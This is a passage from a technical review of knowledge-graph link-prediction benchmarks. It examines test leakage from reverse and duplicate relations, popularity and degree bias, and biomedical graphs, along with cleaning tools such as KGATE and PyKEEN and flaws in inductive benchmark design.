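Other researchers have changed the test differently. *Sem@K* (2023), which measures whether a model's answers are at least of the right type, uses a version called YAGO3-37K that keeps only difficult relations in the validation and test sets. *KGATE* (2026), a software package for training embedding models, can keep both relations of a duplicate pair and delete from training only the copies of validation and test triples. This preserves more of the graph but repeats a fault of FB15k-237. If the training set lists a club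 for a player under "plays for", that club can never be the correct answer to a test query about the player's affiliation, although it would usually be a good guess.

By default, the package flags two relations as near-duplicates if their overlap exceeds 80%. If it requires both overlaps to exceed that threshold, as Akrami and colleagues did for FB15k, YAGO3-10 would pass this check too.

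## Datasets built to avoid the problem

A cleaned dataset keeps the original's source and choice of entities, and often some of its faults. Between 2020 and 2023, several groups designed datasets with leakage in mind from the start. Two of them built new datasets, CoDEx and InferWiki, from Wikidata, the collaborative knowledge base that replaced Freebase. Others sorted or extended the older datasets by pattern, and one group rebuilt Freebase at full size. The groups' designs differ on whether a test should contain symmetric and reverse relations.

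### CoDEx and the popularity baseline

Safavi and Koutra (2020), in *CoDEx*, wanted a replacement for the Freebase samples that would be harder to solve with trivial rules. They built it in five steps:

1. Choose types of entity and relation in 13 domains, such as airlines and the relation "airline alliance".
2. Ask Wikidata for every triple that has one of these relations and a head of one of these types. This returned 380,038 entities, 75 relations and 1,156,222 triples.
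3. Keep only a dense core, in which every entity has at least k links to the rest of the core.
4. Compare the entity pairs of every two relations in both directions, and drop a relation if more than 50% of its pairs match those of another.
5. Split the triples at random, 90% for training and 5% each for validation and testing, with no entity or relation in the smaller sets that the training set lacks.

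Three values of k gave three datasets:

| | k | Entities | Relations | Triples | Share of triples in symmetric relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoDEx-S | 15 | 2,034 | 42 | 36,543 | 17.5% |
| CoDEx-M | 10 | 17,050 | 51 | 206,205 | 4.0% |
| CoDEx-L | 5 | 77,951 | 69 | 612,437 | 3.3% |

The 50% threshold is strict enough to catch the two overlapping relations in YAGO3-10, and step 5 excludes entities that never appear in the training set, which are a problem in WN18RR. Step 3 favors well-documented entities, as such steps usually do. CoDEx-M keeps only 4.5% of the entities that the first query returned.

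The main evidence that CoDEx is harder comes from a popularity baseline. Safavi and Koutra's version first removes the answers that the training set already gives for the query. They compared it with the best embedding model they had for each dataset:

| | Baseline MRR | Best embedding model's MRR | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| FB15k-237 | .236 | .356 (RESCAL) | .120 |
| CoDEx-M | .135 | .337 (ComplEx) | .202 |

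The embedding models score about the same on FB15k-237 and CoDEx-M, but popularity can explain two thirds of the score on FB15k-237 and two fifths on CoDEx-M. On FB15k-237, the embedding model gains less than five percentage points over the popularity baseline for nearly 40% of the test triples, and for 15% it gains nothing or does worse.

Two kinds of relation account for this. In about 16% of FB15k-237's test triples, the relation has one entity filling at least half of its head or tail positions, compared with 1.3% in CoDEx-M. Eleven of FB15k-237's relations have only one possible tail. About another 12.7% of its test queries have relations that link entities to a fixed set of values, such as the months in the city–climate relation, and removing the known answers leaves the baseline with few candidates.

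CoDEx still has some leakage because its cleaning step, like that of WN18, misses symmetric relations. It keeps five of them: "spouse", "unmarried partner", "sibling", "shares border with" and "diplomatic relation". With 90% of the triples in training, at most about 4% of CoDEx-M's test triples can have a reversed copy in the training set, compared with a third in WN18RR. In CoDEx-S the limit is about 16%, enough to affect how models rank. On "diplomatic relation", ComplEx has an MRR of .859 and RESCAL .490. If that gap held for every symmetric relation, it would contribute about .064 to ComplEx's overall lead on CoDEx-S, which is .061. Safavi and Koutra recommend CoDEx-S only for debugging and for slow methods, which seems right.

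CoDEx also includes plausible false triples for triple classification, a separate task in which a model labels each triple true or false. To find them, Safavi and Koutra took seemingly wrong answers that a trained model had ranked in its top ten, kept those of the right type, and checked them by hand. One example is (Frédéric Chopin, occupation, conductor). On CoDEx-M, TransE classifies 98.6% of triples correctly when the false ones are random and 79.7% when they come from this list. Part of the drop is expected because the false triples came from the same five kinds of model that were tested. Even so, the result shows that a near-perfect score against random false triples is weak evidence that a model can recognize plausible ones as false.

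### InferWiki: test facts that follow from training facts

A model can score low on CoDEx or FB15k-237 because it is weak or because the answer can't be inferred from the training data. In *Are Missing Links Predictable?*, Cao, Ji and colleagues (2021) give the example of an FB15k-237 query for a man's location. The expected answer is Florida, but the related training facts are that he was born in Atlanta and is American. They built InferWiki so that every true test triple follows from training triples by some rule.

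The dataset was built from two samples of a September 2019 copy of Wikidata, one of 8.6 million triples for finding rules and one of 1.3 million to supply the data. On the large sample, AnyBURL found 168,996 rules with a confidence above 10%. One rule is that if x is married to y and x is the father of z, then y is the mother of z. Wherever a rule applied in the small sample, the triples that met its conditions went into the training set and the triple it concluded went into the test set. Using separate samples was meant to stop a rule miner from finding the same rules again.

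Cao and colleagues then lengthened some of the chains by replacing a premise with other triples that imply it. This raised the average chain from 1.5 steps to 2.9 and the longest from four to nine. Finally, they removed triples of the most frequent patterns until they judged the mix balanced. The larger version, InferWiki64k, has 64,718 entities and 7,747 true test triples. The smaller, InferWiki16k, has 16,288 entities and 3,398 test triples from rules with higher confidence.

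Scores are higher than on FB15k-237, as they should be if the questions have answers. TuckER reaches an MRR of .754 on InferWiki16k, and ConvE reaches .575 on InferWiki64k. The results by pattern are more informative. These are Hits@1 scores for tail queries on InferWiki64k, where "hierarchy" means that one relation implies another in the same direction:

| Model | Symmetry | Inversion | Hierarchy | Composition |
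|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | .000 | .049 | .479 | .211 |
| ComplEx | .130 | .279 | .502 | .368 |
| RotatE | .191 | .246 | .694 | .477 |
| TuckER | .527 | .612 | .850 | .625 |
| ConvE | .558 | .668 | .855 | .602 |
| AnyBURL (rules) | .782 | .793 | .782 | .686 |

The results in the symmetry column are surprising because ComplEx and RotatE rank the right answer first less than a fifth of the time, although both can represent symmetric relations exactly and reproduce them almost perfectly on WN18RR. *Revisiting Inferential Benchmarks for Knowledge Graph Completion* (Liu, Cuenca Grau and colleagues, 2023) suggests that if premises go into training and conclusions into the test, a model can't learn that one implies the other because it never sees them together. This explanation is incomplete, because AnyBURL also learns from examples and gets 78% of the symmetric queries right. The training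 set must therefore contain some complete examples, perhaps because one rule's conclusion is often another rule's premise.

AnyBURL has an advantage, as Cao and colleagues acknowledge, because its rules were used to select the test triples. The true test triples therefore include only facts that its kind of rule can infer, and leave out those that follow from the graph only in other ways.

### Datasets sorted by pattern

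Another approach is to build separate datasets for each pattern. Sadeghi, Abdul Malik and colleagues (2021), in *Relational Pattern Benchmarking on the Knowledge Graph Link Prediction Task*, made 32 of them, one for each combination of two sources, four patterns (symmetry, antisymmetry, inversion and one relation implying another) and four settings. The settings differ in which entities from the test triples also occur in training: all of them, none, one per triple, or both in half of the triples.

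The datasets sorted by pattern are drawn from FB15k and WN18. Sorting gives a model separate scores on inversion and antisymmetry, so an average doesn't hide the leak. But the subsets are small. The WN18 set for implied relations with known entities has 2,027 training triples and only 12 test triples, or 24 queries. DistMult's Hits@10 of .29 on that set means it ranked the correct answer in the top ten for seven queries.

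Some of the results are also hard to interpret. RotatE's MRR is .95 on all of WN18 but .003 on the set that contains only its inverse patterns, with known entities. Either the new split removed the mirrored copies that made the pattern easy or the model trained badly on so few triples. On the symmetric set, RotatE has an MRR of .979 and a Hits@10 of .751. These can't both be correct, because the quarter of the answers outside the top ten could add at most .02 to the MRR, which limits it to about .77.

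GraIL, a neural network that scores a triple from the links around its two entities, was probably also tested differently from the embedding models. When all the test entities are new, it never puts the right answer in the top ten, except in a very few cases on one set, yet its MRR is .020 to .030, equivalent to ranking the answer about 33rd to 50th every time. A model that weak could hardly do this against thousands of candidates, so GraIL probably ranked each answer in a list of about 50, while the embedding models, with MRRs near .0002, ranked it against every entity. If so, GraIL's near-perfect scores with known entities are not comparable with theirs.

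### Benchmarks with planted rules

Liu and colleagues wanted to know whether a model can learn a given rule, including when the rule does not apply. They planted rules in existing graphs and produced 37 benchmarks, 31 from the triples of FB15k-237 and WN18RR and six from a synthetic graph called LUBM. For the first 31, they did the following:

1. Take one pattern, such as composition, and fill it with relations from the graph. Keep the rules whose if-part matches most often.
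2. Apply each rule and collect the conclusions that the graph lacks. Draw a limited number, at most 200 per rule on the Freebase data.
3. Put 80% of these in training, with the whole original graph, and 10% each in validation and testing.
4. Add an equal number of false triples to each set.

The training set therefore contains premises together with their conclusions, as well as the premises of every test conclusion. Liu and colleagues accept rules that don't make sense, such as "if x speaks y, then x is located in y", because they are testing whether a model can learn a pattern, regardless of whether it is true.

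Step 4 matters most. Suppose the planted rule is that someone who is a parent of y and gave birth to y is y's mother. A model might learn the simpler rule that every parent is a mother. If the false triples contain random entities, hardly any will name a father as his child's mother, so the mistake will barely affect the model's score. One of their methods drops a condition from the rule, applies the rest, and uses the wrong conclusions as false triples. The table shows the average AUC-ROC of eight systems on the Freebase benchmarks as the false triples become harder to reject.

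| Source of the false triples | Symmetry | Two conditions together |
|---|---|---|
| Random replacement of the tail | 90.9% | 96.0% |
| Random triples from the entities and relations in the rules | 88.0% | 91.7% |
| Replacement by entities that occur in a similar position | 85.5% | 89.3% |
| Conclusions of rules with a condition missing | not applicable | 85.6% |

Rule miners often made this mistake. AnyBURL recovered 96% of the planted symmetry rules exactly and 34% of the compositions, but none of the rules with two conditions on the same pair, which it cannot express. It learned shorter, looser rules instead. On a pattern of four links in a ring, it accepted 99.9% of the true conclusions, but 42% of the conclusions it accepted were false. RotatE was more accurate on this pattern, with an AUC-ROC of 83.4% against AnyBURL's 67.8%. The embedding models also learn from the false training triples,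 which AnyBURL ignores.

When the procedure picks false triples, it excludes only those already in the dataset. If a rule has more than 200 new conclusions, the ones left over are true by that rule, but the published definitions don't prevent some of them from entering the test as false.

### Freebase at full size

Shirvani-Mahdavi and colleagues rebuilt the source of FB15k. They removed the schema and administrative records, which make up 31% of the triples in Freebase86m, the earlier full-size version. Then they produced four variants, with or without reverse triples and with either mediator nodes or the joined edges that replace them. To find reverse relations they used Freebase's own list, so they did not have to choose an overlap threshold. They tested five embedding models on each variant:

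| Facts with several participants | Reverse triples | Entities | Relations | Triples | MRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joined edges | removed | 46.1 million | 3,055 | 125 million | .66 to .80 |
| Joined edges | kept | 46.1 million | 5,028 | 239 million | .94 to .96 |
| Mediator nodes | removed | 59.9 million | 2,641 | 134 million | .57 to .73 |
| Mediator nodes | kept | 59.9 million | 4,425 | 244 million | .88 to .94 |

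Keeping the reverse triples raises a model's MRR by .16 to .31. Using joined edges has a smaller effect, .02 to .10 when reverse triples are absent. FB15k-237 also has joined edges, so models' scores on it are probably somewhat higher than they would be if the dataset had kept each award or roster entry as one event.

Shirvani-Mahdavi and colleagues also report that models do far better on the full Freebase than on the small samples, and they suggest that size may be the reason. With the same software, TransE has an MRR of .24 on FB15k-237 and .67 on its full-size counterpart. The mean ranks make this comparison doubtful, because TransE's is 258 among FB15k-237's 14,541 entities but 48 among the counterpart's 46 million. The paper describes ranking against every entity, but a mean rank that low suggests that the software used a much shorter list of candidates. The comparisons among the four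 variants should still hold, since they share the same procedure.

In *On Large-Scale Evaluation of Embedding Models for Knowledge Graph Completion* (Shirvani-Mahdavi, Akrami and Li, 2025), the group used two of these variants to measure how much incomplete data distorts scores. They trained models on a random tenth of the data and ranked the answers twice, first filtering out only the true answers in that tenth and then those in the full dataset. MRR was 4% to 7% higher with the second filter; TransE's, for example, rose from .73 to .77. The real effect is larger, since the full Freebase is incomplete too.

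### When is a regularity a leak?

These datasets differ in how they treat reverse and symmetric relations. CoDEx drops reverse relations and keeps symmetric ones, and Safavi and Koutra criticize FB15k-237 because its last cleaning step makes symmetry impossible to test. Cao and colleagues include both patterns in InferWiki because they think models should learn them, as long as the designers control how many there are. Shirvani-Mahdavi and colleagues would leave out reverse triples, or at least keep both triples of a pair in the same set.

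Akrami and colleagues' criterion is whether the evidence for a prediction would exist when someone needs that prediction. This depends on how a graph gets its facts, and the logical form of a pattern isn't enough to determine it.

Reverse pairs in Freebase cause test leakage because both triples were always added together. If one contributor recorded people's children and another recorded people's parents, either record might be missing, so using one to predict the other would be legitimate.

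If a graph stores (Ann, spouse, Bob) and (Bob, spouse, Ann) together, predicting one from the other is as pointless as in Freebase. In YAGO, one of the two may really be missing, because YAGO takes facts from Wikipedia, where the article about Ann may mention a marriage that the article about Bob leaves out. A random split does not show which situation applies, because a test triple whose reverse is in training always comes from a couple that the graph recorded twice. Such a triple can stand in for couples recorded once, but only if the graph has such couples. Even then, a single rule would fill every gap, as with "plays for" in YAGO3-10.

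A composition rule usually passes the test. One such rule in CoDEx-L, with a confidence of 71%, is that an organization comes from its founder's country of citizenship. The founder, the citizenship and the organization's country are separate facts, and an editor can easily enter two of them without the third. The rule is also wrong in the other 29% of cases, which leaves something for a better model to learn. The three-way links of a Freebase award nomination have the same form but fail the test, because all the joined edges came from one mediator node and were added together.

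Splitting by date avoids having to judge each relation. *What is Learned in Knowledge Graph Embeddings?* (2021) describes how ogbl-wikikg, a Wikidata benchmark, was built by taking the graph at three dates and using the links added in the two intervals for validation and testing. If editors enter both directions of a marriage at the same time, both go into the same set, so neither can be used to predict the other. If they add the second direction a year later, the first is in training, which is fair because a person filling gaps at that date would have had it. However, the test facts reflect editors' habits, since they are the ones people happened to add next.

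Part of the disagreement is about whether a score should estimate how useful a model would be on a real graph or show whether it can learn a pattern such as symmetry. An estimate of usefulness should leave out evidence that would never be available. Testing whether a model can learn symmetry requires symmetric examples, which Liu and colleagues' planted rules provide without anyone mistaking the result for accuracy on real facts.

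### Facts that nobody could predict

Akrami and colleagues took the low scores on cleaned datasets to mean that link prediction has no truly effective automated solution. But Rossi and colleagues suspected that many of the remaining test facts in WN18 may be impossible for anyone to infer, so the scores may also be low because the best possible score is low.

Cao and colleagues applied InferWiki's rules to CoDEx-M and found that only 7,050 of its 20,622 validation and test triples, or 34%, followed from the training set, though this is a rough estimate. Some models did much better on these triples. ConvE's MRR was .450, compared with the .318 that Safavi and Koutra had reported for the whole test set, and TuckER's was .451, compared with .328.

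If the share is the same in the test set alone, these figures imply that both models still reach an MRR of about .25 on the other two thirds, the triples that no rule supports. This is approximate because the two studies trained the models separately, but it is well above the .135 that popularity gets on CoDEx-M as a whole. The embedding models must therefore have found evidence that the rules missed, or at least made a good guess at the type of answer. The comparison supports little more than this, because the same set of results reports a Hits@1 for RotatE that is higher than its MRR, which is impossible.

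Cao and colleagues had annotators label triples as true, false or unknown, where "unknown" meant that the triple is false in reality but the training data gives no grounds for saying so. Independent annotators agreed with the labels 84.3% of the time on a sample of 300. In 85% of the disagreements that Cao and colleagues re-examined, people preferred "unknown" where the dataset had a definite answer. So even when a rule is guaranteed to support each test answer, a careful person would decline to answer some of the questions.

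Ordinary link prediction requires a model to rank some answer first, so the model can't label a fact as unknown. InferWiki16k tests this ability by asking models to label triples true, false or unknown. ConvE, the best of five models, was right 80.3% of the time, compared with 89.7% when unknown triples counted as false. Restricting a test to inferable facts makes the scores easier to interpret, but someone completing a real graph doesn't know in advance which missing facts are inferable, and would need a model that can identify them.

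### Use in 2025 and 2026

The older datasets remain in wide use. Shirvani-Mahdavi and colleagues reviewed papers from 12 leading conferences in 2022 and found 53 that used common link-prediction datasets. Of these, 48 used data from Freebase and eight from Wikidata. Only three used Freebase at full size, and all three used the flawed Freebase86m.

Their 2025 paper names FB15k, FB15k-237, WN18, WN18RR, NELL-995 and YAGO3-10 as the most widely used benchmarks. The list includes both of the original leaky datasets and none of the datasets in this section. In 2026, Shan and Luo were still training on the original YAGO3-10. Some researchers have used CoDEx as an additional dataset, including Shomer and colleagues in their work on popularity, and at least the group that rebuilt Freebase has used its new version. The change is probably slow partly because a paper on a new method needs published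 scores to compare with, and most of those are on the old datasets.

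## Biomedical knowledge graphs: the same faults where predictions are used

An inflated score can misdirect laboratory work in drug research, where researchers use link prediction to decide what to test, whereas on FB15k it mostly misleads people who compare models. A query such as (rheumatoid arthritis, associates, ?) returns a ranked list of genes that a drug might target. *Implications of Topological Imbalance for Representation Learning on Biomedical Knowledge Graphs* (Bonner, Kirik and colleagues, 2021) cites a project in which experts narrowed the 600 top-ranked genes for this disease to 55 for experiments. Graphs of genes, drugs and diseases have the same redundancy and skew as the general-knowledge benchmarks, and their usual test sets also differ from the cases where researchers most need predictions.

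### Where the copies come from

*Is there data leakage in protein-protein interaction prediction using knowledge graphs?* (2021) points out that biomedical databases routinely import data from one another. A graph that merges several of them can therefore easily contain the same fact more than once, and Hetionet merges 29 public sources. Many biological relations, such as interactions between proteins, are also symmetric, so a graph that stores both directions leaks in the same way as WN18RR.

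*VitaGraph* (2025) reports both kinds of copy in the dataset it cleans and extends, where several relation names can stand for one interaction. Leakage was substantial in the data for protein interactions and drug repurposing (finding new uses for existing drugs), but absent in the data for side effects.

### Three problems under one name

Brière, Stosskopf and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the impact of data leakage*, distinguish three problems, call all of them leakage, and test each with its own control:

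| Problem | Control |
|---|---|
| Training contains copies of test triples | Delete the copies from training and compare scores |
| The model relies on degree | Shuffle the drug–disease triples while preserving every entity's degree |
| The test set differs from real use | Test on drug–disease pairs from an outside database |

They used Hetionet, BioKG and ShepherdKG, a graph of over five million triples built for diagnosing rare diseases. They trained seven embedding models and three graph neural networks, which compute an entity's embedding from those of its neighbors and then score triples with RESCAL's formula.

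ShepherdKG listed its drug–drug triples in both directions, so Brière and colleagues deleted one triple from each mirrored pair, about 1.34 million in all. They then looked for overlapping relations and Cartesian product relations, with all thresholds at 80%, and found none. Because most models treat every relation as directed, they added a reversed copy of each drug–drug, disease–disease and protein–protein triple under a new relation name. They split one version of the graph at random, which spread these copies across training and test. In the other version, they deleted from training the copy of every validation and test triple.

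| Model | MRR with copies | MRR without copies |
|---|---|---|
| ComplEx | .46 | .30 |
| RESCAL | .41 | .38 |
| ANALOGY | .41 | .32 |
| HolE | .39 | .32 |
| TransE | .23 | .22 |

ComplEx ranks first among the embedding models with the copies and fourth without them. On disease–disease triples, ComplEx and ANALOGY reached MRRs of up to .6 with the copies but less than .1 without them. The overall MRR of the graph neural networks changed by at most .006. The general pattern was the same on BioKG and Hetionet.

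The researchers introduced this leak themselves, so the table doesn't show how far leakage raised scores in earlier papers on these graphs. The leak is realistic, though, because people often add reversed triples to make undirected relations usable.

The ranking of the models is less reliable than the before-and-after comparison, because every model used the same embedding size and learning rate. DistMult, for example, had an MRR below .15 on the three redundant relations even with the copies in training. Its symmetric formula should make copying easy, so the low score suggests poor training.

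The model with the best overall average can also be the wrong one for a particular application. *A Review of Biomedical Datasets Relating to Drug Discovery* (2021) observes that papers often average over all relations, although most applications involve only one. For drug repurposing, that relation is "indication", which links a drug to a disease it treats. Without the copies, the graph neural network GCNmax had the best overall MRR on ShepherdKG, .46, but scored below .07 on indications. RESCAL scored .38 overall and .27 on indications.

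### Target lists that follow degree

Bonner and colleagues trained TransE on Hetionet and had it rank genes for each of the graph's 137 diseases. The model had learned that the answer must be a gene, since genes scored well above other entities. Among the genes, the score rose with degree for every disease. For two rare diseases, many high-degree genes even outranked genes that the training set links to the disease. The table gives results for held-out disease–gene triples:

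| Degree of the correct gene | Mean rank | MRR | Hits@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 | 301 | .053 | 11.8% |
| Under 200 | 4,354 | .006 | 1.2% |

Four other models showed the same pattern, and so did TransE on two other graphs and three other tasks, including drug repurposing.

This correlation isn't necessarily a fault, because a gene with known roles in several diseases is a better guess for another disease than a gene nobody has studied, as Bonner and colleagues accept. To test whether the number of links alone could raise a gene's rank, they changed the graph and retrained the model. The gene TRG has a single triple in Hetionet and ranked last for both breast cancer and a rare eye disease. After they gave it random, biologically meaningless links, it ranked among the most likely genes for both.

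Their other example is UBC, a gene for a protein that helps cells break down other proteins. It has over 9,300 triples, mostly with other genes and only one with a disease. TransE ranked it in the top 100 for every disease in Hetionet. Replacing UBC's links with random ones of the same type raised its rank further. UBC would probably make a poor drug target, because interfering with it would disturb many other processes. In OpenBioLink, another biomedical graph, UBC is only the sixth most connected gene, and it ranked between 232nd and 3,329th for the five diseases they examined.

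Shomer and colleagues found that an answer's triples with other relations mattered little on FB15k-237. UBC has almost no triples with the relation in question, so its high rank must come from its triples with other relations. The finding may not hold for extreme outliers like UBC.

Hetionet has two other relations between diseases and genes, "upregulates" and "downregulates", which Bonner and colleagues suspected would leak test answers. But genes with such a link to the disease scored about the same as genes of similar degree without one. Following degree and ignoring direct evidence is the opposite of the problem on FB15k, where models copied answers.

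### Is it only degree?

Brière and colleagues tested whether degree alone explains link-prediction scores by shuffling the diseases among the indication triples, so that each drug and disease kept its number of triples but the pairs became random. On ShepherdKG, RESCAL's MRR on indications fell from .27 to .02, and ComplEx's from .20 to .02, so degree alone can't explain the original scores.

This is compatible with the gene rankings. A model can rank well-connected entities higher throughout its list and still use specific links to choose among them. The shuffle tests whether the model recovers hidden drug–disease triples, whereas Bonner and colleagues examined the whole ranking, including genes with no recorded link to the disease.

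The result on BioKG was more worrying, because GCNmax had an MRR of .50 on the shuffled indications, close to its .54 on the original ones. Random pairs contain no medical knowledge, so the model must have used degree or some other structural feature that survived the shuffle. Sardina and colleagues describe a 2024 study consistent with this, in which Zietz and colleagues split Hetionet into one graph per relation and recovered the links in each with high accuracy from features such as degree. However, predicting links within a single relation is simpler than ranking answers in the full graph.

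### Drugs for rare diseases

The third control uses drug–disease pairs from Orphanet, a database of rare diseases. In 829 of its 4,915 pairs, both the drug and the disease are in ShepherdKG. Brière and colleagues removed from the graph the 164 pairs it already contained and used all 829 as a separate test. RESCAL's Hits@10 was 46% on ordinary test indications and 3.1% on these pairs, and its MRR fell from .27 to .016. On BioKG, GCNmax's MRR fell from .54 to .002.

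This isn't leakage as Akrami and colleagues define it, because no training triple reveals the answer. The random test set is easier than the task that matters. The drugs in the Orphanet pairs have a median of 529 training triples, compared with 1,196 for those in the random test set.

Fewer triples can explain only part of the drop. Brière and colleagues also made "cold-start" splits, in which the test drugs or the test diseases have no indications in training but keep their other triples. RESCAL still had an MRR of .16 for those drugs and .09 for those diseases, far above its score on Orphanet. Brière and colleagues don't establish what else makes the Orphanet pairs so hard, but their results show that a cold-start split, which many would consider strict, can overestimate performance on rare diseases severalfold.

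Brière and colleagues recommend splitting the data by date. The 2021 work on protein interactions did this by training on archived data and testing only on interactions discovered later.

### How KGATE deletes the copies

*KGATE*, the software package from October 2026, comes from the same research group and automates their control for copies. It uses the overlap measures that Akrami and colleagues applied to FB15k:

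1. Compare the entity pairs of every two relations across the whole graph, both as they stand and with one relation reversed. Flag near-duplicates and near-reverses.
2. Flag Cartesian product relations.
3. For an undirected relation, add a reversed copy of each triple under a new name, and treat the two relations as reverses.
4. Split the triples into training, validation and test sets.
5. For each validation or test triple in a flagged pair of relations, delete its copy from training.
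6. For a Cartesian product relation, put all triples with the same head (or the same tail) in the same set.
7. Keep the deleted triples in the list of known facts for filtered ranking.

Step 7 avoids a fault of YAGO3-10-DR, where deleting one direction of "has neighbor" caused true neighbors to be scored as wrong answers. With KGATE, a model is not penalized for ranking a deleted true triple highly.

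Step 6 probably achieves less. Even if all of Tokyo's months are in the test set, the model can still learn from other cities that the answer must be a month. Filtered ranking then removes the other correct months from the candidates, which makes the right one easy to rank first, as on FB15k.

### Deleting the question or the evidence

FB15k-237 was built by deleting triples from both the training and test sets, while KGATE deletes only the training copies. Both methods lower the score, but for different reasons.

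Suppose a test has 100 queries, and the training set contains copies of 60 of them. The model ranks the correct answer first for each of those 60 and has an MRR of .30 on the other 40, so its overall MRR is .72. Deleting the 60 queries from the test lowers the MRR to .30, even though the model's answers haven't changed. Removing the copies from the training set instead keeps all 100 queries in the test, but the model must answer the 60 without them. If its MRR is .20 on those and stays at .30 on the other 40, the overall MRR is .24.

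Deleting queries changes what the test measures, and it removed some legitimate questions from FB15k-237. Deleting training copies keeps the original mix of questions, but a fact stored under two relations can still count twice in the average. It also removes triples from the training graph, about 270,000 in ShepherdKG, and an entity with very few triples could lose all of them, as some word senses did in WN18RR.

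With KGATE, a training link becomes evidence against an answer, as described for YAGO3-10, only where two relations overlap incompletely. If the relations are perfect reverses, every remaining training triple in one has a known partner in the other, and the filter removes that partner from the candidates.

### What other libraries check

KGATE's developers compare it with five other libraries. They credit PyKEEN and PyTorch Geometric with "basic" leakage control, meaning a check for exact duplicates, and list none for TorchKGE, LibKGE and AmpliGraph. The code and documentation of three of these libraries give a fuller picture:

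| Library | Finds redundant relations itself | What it does about them |
|---|---|---|
| KGATE | Duplicates, reverses, Cartesian products | Deletes copies from training |
| PyKEEN | Duplicates, reverses | Deletes whole relations from every set |
| TorchKGE | Duplicates, reverses, Cartesian products | Reports them |
| PyTorch Geometric | No | Splits reverse links together if the user declares them |

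TorchKGE added its detection functions in May 2020 (*History*), but they only return lists and counts, so the user has to do the cleaning (*Utils*). PyTorch Geometric's split function depends on the user knowing which relations are reverses (*torch_geometric.transforms.RandomLinkSplit*).

PyKEEN's tool does more than its "basic" rating suggests, but it has two gaps. It never compares a relation with itself, so it misses symmetric relations such as protein interactions, as the cleaning of WN18 did. It also measures overlap in the training set alone, after the split, using the Jaccard similarity of the two relations' entity pairs. If a random split puts a share p of the triples in training, two perfect reverses have an expected similarity there of about

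$$\frac{p^2}{1-(1-p)^2}=\frac{p}{2-p}$$

This is .69 for FB15k and .88 for WN18, both below the tool's default threshold of .97. With that setting, the tool should miss nearly all reverse relations in either dataset except very small relations. A user can avoid this by lowering the threshold or running the tool on the whole graph before splitting it.

The choice of library can affect predictions even without leakage. KGATE's developers trained TransE with the same settings in seven libraries, and its MRR on FB15k-237 ranged from .059 to .242. On a biomedical graph, they compared six libraries' top ten predicted interaction partners for each of ten genes. Two libraries' lists typically shared one to five genes. The settings won't have suited every library and the training was short, so longer training might bring the results closer together. On these results, two laboratories using the same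 model and data in different libraries could end up testing mostly different genes.

A check for overlapping relations can't find leaks that depend on how researchers later use the embeddings. *Artemis*, a 2026 system for prioritizing drug targets, passes gene embeddings to a second model that predicts whether a drug could act on a gene. If the graph links known target genes to drugs, the embeddings can encode the answer, so its developers delete all of those triples before training.

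## Inductive benchmarks: a new setting built from the old data

An embedding model can't predict anything about an entity that was missing from its training graph, such as a newly discovered protein, because it has no embedding for it. In inductive link prediction, a model is tested on a graph whose entities, and sometimes relations, were absent from its training data. The ordinary setting, with the same entities in training and testing, is called transductive. Researchers cut most inductive benchmarks out of older datasets, including FB15k-237 and WN18RR. This leaves some queries with only a few possible answers and places the correct answer unusually close to the entity in the query. A baseline that learns nothing from the training graph scores almost as high as a well-known pretrained model.

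### Cutting two graphs out of one

A model can handle unseen entities if it learns patterns that don't mention specific entities. For example, the pattern that a film usually has the same genre as its prequel applies to any set of films, but the pattern that people born in Amsterdam are Dutch is useless in a graph without Amsterdam.

Teru, Denis and Hamilton (2019), in *Inductive Relation Prediction by Subgraph Reasoning*, introduced both the neural network GraIL and the benchmarks that most later work uses. They built each benchmark as follows:

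1. Pick several entities at random from an existing dataset.
2. Add their neighbors and their neighbors' neighbors, with a cap on how many join at each step. The triples among these entities form the training graph.
3. Remove the training graph from the dataset and repeat steps 1 and 2 on the rest. This gives the target graph, which shares no entities with the training graph.
4. Hold out 10% of the target graph's triples as the test set. The model can see the other triples when it makes predictions.

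They did this four times each for FB15k-237, WN18RR and NELL-995, a dataset of facts that a program extracted from web pages. The 12 splits are small. The smallest FB15k-237 split has 1,594 entities in its training graph and 1,093 in its target graph, with 205 test triples. Later benchmarks use similar cuts, and some also put new relations in the target graph.

### Ranking against 50 random candidates

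GraIL extracts and processes a separate piece of the graph for every candidate, which is slow. Teru and colleagues therefore ranked each correct answer against only 50 random entities, and most later papers did the same.

Ott, Meilicke and Stuckenschmidt (2024), in *Reevaluation of Inductive Link Prediction*, built a baseline to show how little this requires. It judges only whether a candidate is the right type of thing. For example, it learns that an entity with a capital probably also has a currency, and it ranks every such entity highly for any currency question. Few of 50 random entities have the right type, so this is usually enough. The table gives Hits@10 averaged over the four Freebase splits:

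| Method | 50 random candidates | All entities |
|---|---|---|
| Type baseline | .938 | .300 |
| NodePiece | .926 | .450 |
| NBFNet | .921 | .664 |
| AnyBURL (rules) | .753 | .584 |

The type baseline beat all 13 methods in the comparison when there were 50 candidates. NodePiece, a neural model that describes an entity by the relations around it, scored well above AnyBURL with 50 candidates but well below it when every entity was a candidate. The type baseline did poorly on the WordNet splits (.240 with 50 candidates) because word senses have no clear types. For models too slow to rank every entity, Ott and colleagues published lists of 50 wrong answers of the right type. The results in the rest of this section come from ranking against all entities.

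### The correct answer is close by

Ranking every entity does not remove a shortcut that Shomer, Revolinsky and Tang (2024), in *Towards Better Benchmark Datasets for Inductive Knowledge Graph Completion*, found in the graphs themselves. They ranked candidates with personalized PageRank, a measure of how easily a random walk from one entity reaches another. At each step the walk follows a random link or, with probability α, jumps back to its starting entity s. The scores of all entities are

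$$\mathbf{pr}_s=\alpha\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}(1-\alpha)^k\,W^k\mathbf{x}_s$$

Here **x**ₛ marks the starting entity, and Wᵏ**x**ₛ gives the probability of being at each entity after k random steps. With α = .15, a two-step route has a weight of .85² = .72 and a five-step route .85⁵ = .44, so nearby entities score higher. The method needs no training. It also ignores relations, so it ranks a person's birthplace, employer and spouse in the same order whichever relation the query contains.

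Even so, it had a Hits@10 of 45% to 77% on the four WordNet splits, where the best trained models had 57% to 83%. On ILPC-large, a split made from Wikidata, it scored 22.5% and the best trained model scored 14.6%. It averaged 42.7% on the four Freebase splits, compared with 2.7% on FB15k-237 itself.

Shomer and colleagues attribute this to the distances between entities. Removing the training graph breaks many paths through the rest of the dataset. Two unrelated entities usually have only a few long paths between them, so they end up much further apart. The two entities of a true triple tend to have several short paths, and some of these remain, so the correct answer stands out because it is near. Across 25 datasets, the difference between the average distance to wrong answers and the average distance to correct ones correlated at .87 with PageRank's Hits@10.

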